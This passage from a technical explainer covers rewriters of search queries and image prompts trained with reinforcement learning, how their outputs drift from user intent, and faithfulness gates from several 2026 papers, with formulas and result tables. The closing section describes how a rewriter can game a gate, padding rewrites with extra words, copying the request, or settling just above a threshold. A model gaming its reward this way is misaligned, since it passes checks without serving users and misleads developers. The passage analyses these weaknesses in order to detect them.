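The training score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose the last version. Over the first 500 steps, drifted rewrites increase only because the model rewrites more requests. After that, the share of rewrites that drift nearly triples. The version from 500 steps looks best because it makes the fewest outputs worse and drifts no more often per rewrite than the untrained model.

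The judge's mistakes affect these figures. If it flags a share $t$ of drifted rewrites and a share $f$ of faithful ones, the true drift rate is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the human labels show that $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 2%. The true rate is then about 3.8% for the untrained rewriter and 15.4% after 2,000 steps, so drift has roughly quadrupled. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Training may produce new kinds of drift that the judge detects at a different rate, so the human-labelled sample should include rewrites from the final version of the rewriter.

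Developers can check whether the score rewards drift by examining the 50 rewrites with the largest gains. If drift were unrelated to the score, about 7 of them would have drifted, matching the overall rate of 14%. If 22 had drifted, that would suggest that drifting raises the score. To show that the score caused the drift, developers would still need to train a second rewriter with an anchored score.

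### A word-overlap gate on the retrieval score

A gate is a part of the score that reduces or removes the reward when a rewrite or its output moves too far from the original request. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used one to train a search rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters. Their retrieval reward is

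$$R_{\text{retrieval}} = g \cdot \gamma_{\text{faith}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{form}}$$

where $g$ measures how many of the top three passages contain the answer and how high they rank, and $\gamma_{\text{form}}$ lowers the reward for badly formatted queries. The faithfulness gate is

$$\gamma_{\text{faith}} = 0.4 + 0.6\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{0.5\,I + 0.5\,E}{0.8}\right)$$

where $I$ is the share of the question's content words that the rewrite keeps, and $E$ is the share of its names, numbers, dates and similar details. This resembles the older query support constraint, which kept the weight of the user's own words high in an expanded query.

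Dividing by 0.8 lets a rewrite lose some words without penalty. The query "Are electric heaters safe for parrots" has four content words and no names, numbers or dates, so we can set $E$ to 1. The rewrite "Are electric heaters safe" keeps three of the four words, which gives $(0.375 + 0.5)/0.8$, or about 1.09. The formula caps this at 1, so the rewrite loses no reward for dropping "parrots". The rewrite "Can a space heater hurt my cockatoo" keeps none of the exact words and has a gate value of 0.775, so it would lose 22.5% of its reward even though it is much closer to what the owner asked.

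The gate also never falls below 0.4. A rewrite that kept none of the user's words but retrieved three passages with the answer would score 0.4, if its format was acceptable. A fully faithful rewrite that retrieved one such passage would score 0.47 if the passage came first, but 0.30 if it came second. Drift is still unlikely to raise the score often, because the passages must contain the answer to the original question.

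Bansal and colleagues also trained versions with a second reward from a language model judge. The judge compared each rewrite with the question on four criteria, with the most weight on whether the rewrite kept the user's intent. The researchers based the criteria on about 100 rewrites graded by people. The table shows how often a passage containing the answer appeared in the results.

| Rewriter | Top 3 | Top 10 |
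|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Prompted with examples, no training | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Trained on hit or miss | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained on the gated retrieval reward | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Trained on the gated reward and the judge | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The gated reward alone did no better than leaving questions unchanged. It beat the hit-or-miss reward, but no version used the same retrieval reward without the gate, so this doesn't show that the gate helped. The gated reward also gives partial credit, and the model can learn from a group of sampled rewrites only if their rewards differ, which was true of 41% of groups with the gated reward and 6.5% with the hit-or-miss reward.

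Adding the judge improved retrieval, and two judges not used in training preferred the resulting answers by small margins. But the criteria also rewarded specific, well-formed queries, so it's unclear how much the intent criterion contributed. Bansal and colleagues didn't measure drift before or after training.

The gate uses almost no compute because it only compares strings, but the judge uses much more. With 79,000 training questions and eight rewrites of each, one pass through the data requires more than 600,000 judgments.

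### An image-similarity gate

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, put a gate on the output instead. Their rewriters of image prompts earned a reward only if the CLIP similarity between the new image $y$ and the original prompt $c$ was above 0.2:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{CLIP}(c, y) > 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second version also rewarded looks. If $\Delta a$ is the gain in aesthetic rating over an image from the original prompt, its reward is

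$$R_{\text{comb}} = e^{\Delta a} \cdot \text{CLIP}(c, y) \cdot R_{\text{gate}}$$

The closest older method is the Boolean filter that used a document for feedback only if it matched the query's main terms. Both methods accept or reject a result by comparing it with the original request.

Shekhawat and colleagues mainly wanted to make the images more varied. Their method, DARS, divides each image's reward by a measure of how many similar images are in the same group, so unusual images get a larger reward. These are the results for one of their two rewriters on image captions. The diversity score is roughly the number of distinct images per prompt.

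| Training | Similarity to original prompt | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 0.27 | 8.6 |
| Gate only, ordinary GRPO | 0.26 | 9.5 |
| Gate only, DARS | 0.22 | 20.1 |
| Gate and looks, ordinary GRPO | 0.24 | 8.8 |
| Gate and looks, DARS | 0.24 | 13.0 |

With only the gate, an image with a similarity of 0.21 gets the same reward as one with 0.27. Ordinary GRPO put little pressure on similarity to fall within the allowed range, but DARS rewarded variety, and similarity fell almost to the threshold. The researchers also varied a setting that controls which images count as similar. Every change that increased diversity lowered similarity, and the one change that reduced diversity raised it again.

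In the second version, similarity also affects the reward above the threshold, but a small gain in the aesthetic rating can offset a drop in similarity. A drop in similarity from 0.27 to 0.24 lowers the reward by 11%, and a gain of 0.12 in the aesthetic rating, which runs from 1 to 10, makes up for that. This may be why similarity fell even without DARS.

Nobody checked the images for missing objects, so it isn't clear whether the lower similarity reflects drift. The experiment also didn't include a version without the gate, so it can't show how much drift the gate prevented. The gate adds little computation, only a similarity calculation, because the system has to generate an image for every rewrite anyway.

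### Small edits and skipped prompts

*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) limits drift while the system is in use. It edits prompts for small language models that run on phones and similar devices. Its three editing models, none of which was trained on a downstream score, correct typos, paraphrase unclear text and add at most three short facts.

POaaS accepts an edit only if the edited prompt $x'$ is close enough in wording to the original prompt $x$. The distance is

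$$D(x,x') = 1 - \left(0.5\,S_{\text{seq}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{jac}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{seq}}$ measures matching stretches of text, $S_{\text{jac}}$ measures shared short sequences of letters and words, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ measures shared words, with less weight on common ones. The usual limit is 0.15 for typo corrections and 0.08 for paraphrases. Losing more than a fifth of the prompt's numbers, quotations, web addresses and capitalized names increases the distance. The edited prompt also can't be more than 2.4 times as long as the original, and separate models check that edits haven't changed the meaning.

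The distance limit protects short prompts better than long ones. If a typo corrector changed "parrots" to "parents" in the owner's six-word question, the distance would be about 0.17, and POaaS would reject the edit. A longer prompt from the owner might read: "My parrot sleeps in the living room. Which electric heaters should I not use near the cage, and how far away should a safe one stand?" Deleting "not" would reverse the first question, but the distance would be below 0.05, so only the models that check meaning could catch the edit.

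POaaS is also meant to leave good prompts alone, as selective expansion did with queries that seemed at risk. It gives each prompt a quality score from 0 to 1, based on typos, completeness, fluency and clarity, and skips prompts that score above 0.75 and have few typos. But with the penalties that Shim and colleagues list, a prompt without typos can't score below 0.85, so the rule would skip all such prompts, even one as vague as "Ruleta Casino". Since POaaS improved results on clean prompts in the experiments, the version they tested must have worked differently from the published rule.

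On a 3-billion-parameter model, POaaS raised average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.7% to 66.0%. When the researchers randomly deleted 15% of the words in the prompts, POaaS raised accuracy from 40.2% to 47.6%. Three other prompt optimizers lowered accuracy, but they add one long, fixed instruction to every prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about limiting drift.

Shim and colleagues tested the system without each of its editing models. Without the fact-adding model, the gain on clean prompts fell from 2.3 points to 0.5. Without the typo corrector, the gain on prompts with 10% of their words deleted fell from 7.0 points to 0.6. They didn't test the system without the distance limit or the skip rule, and they don't report how often either blocked an edit. The questions had fixed correct answers, so frequent serious drift would probably have lowered accuracy. But many prompts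 could still have gotten worse despite an average gain of two points.

For each prompt, editing adds about 0.95 seconds, 48 tokens and 1.4 calls to the editing models. This overhead is small for a server but noticeable on a phone.

### How a rewriter can exploit a gate

A gate measures fidelity imperfectly, so a rewriter trained with one can learn to pass it without staying faithful to the request. The word-overlap gate checks which of the request's words a rewrite keeps, but not what the rewrite adds. "Electric heaters safe parrots best heater deals home heating tips" gets a full score, although a search engine would probably return mostly shopping pages. The extra words dilute the request, as they did in TikTok's long rewrites. Copying the request also passes the gate, which could encourage the copying that *SAGE* reports.

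Another weakness of a pass-or-fail gate is that it treats all rewrites above the threshold as equally faithful. Suppose rewrite B, about heater fumes and parrots, has a score of 0.70 and a fidelity of 0.95. Another rewrite, "are electric heaters safe for pets", has a score of 0.75 and a fidelity of 0.60. With a gate at 0.5, both pass and the less faithful one wins. Multiplying score by fidelity instead gives B 0.67 and the other rewrite 0.45. A sign of this problem is that more rewrites fall just above the threshold as training continues.

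A rewriter can't learn to exploit a check that never affects its training. POaaS's editing models weren't rewarded for staying within its distance limit, so a harmful edit gets through this check only by chance. That protection disappears if developers later train the models on edits that passed the check, or choose between versions of the models by how often their edits pass.

For the same reason, a test of a gate needs both a separate measure of fidelity and a second rewriter trained without the gate.
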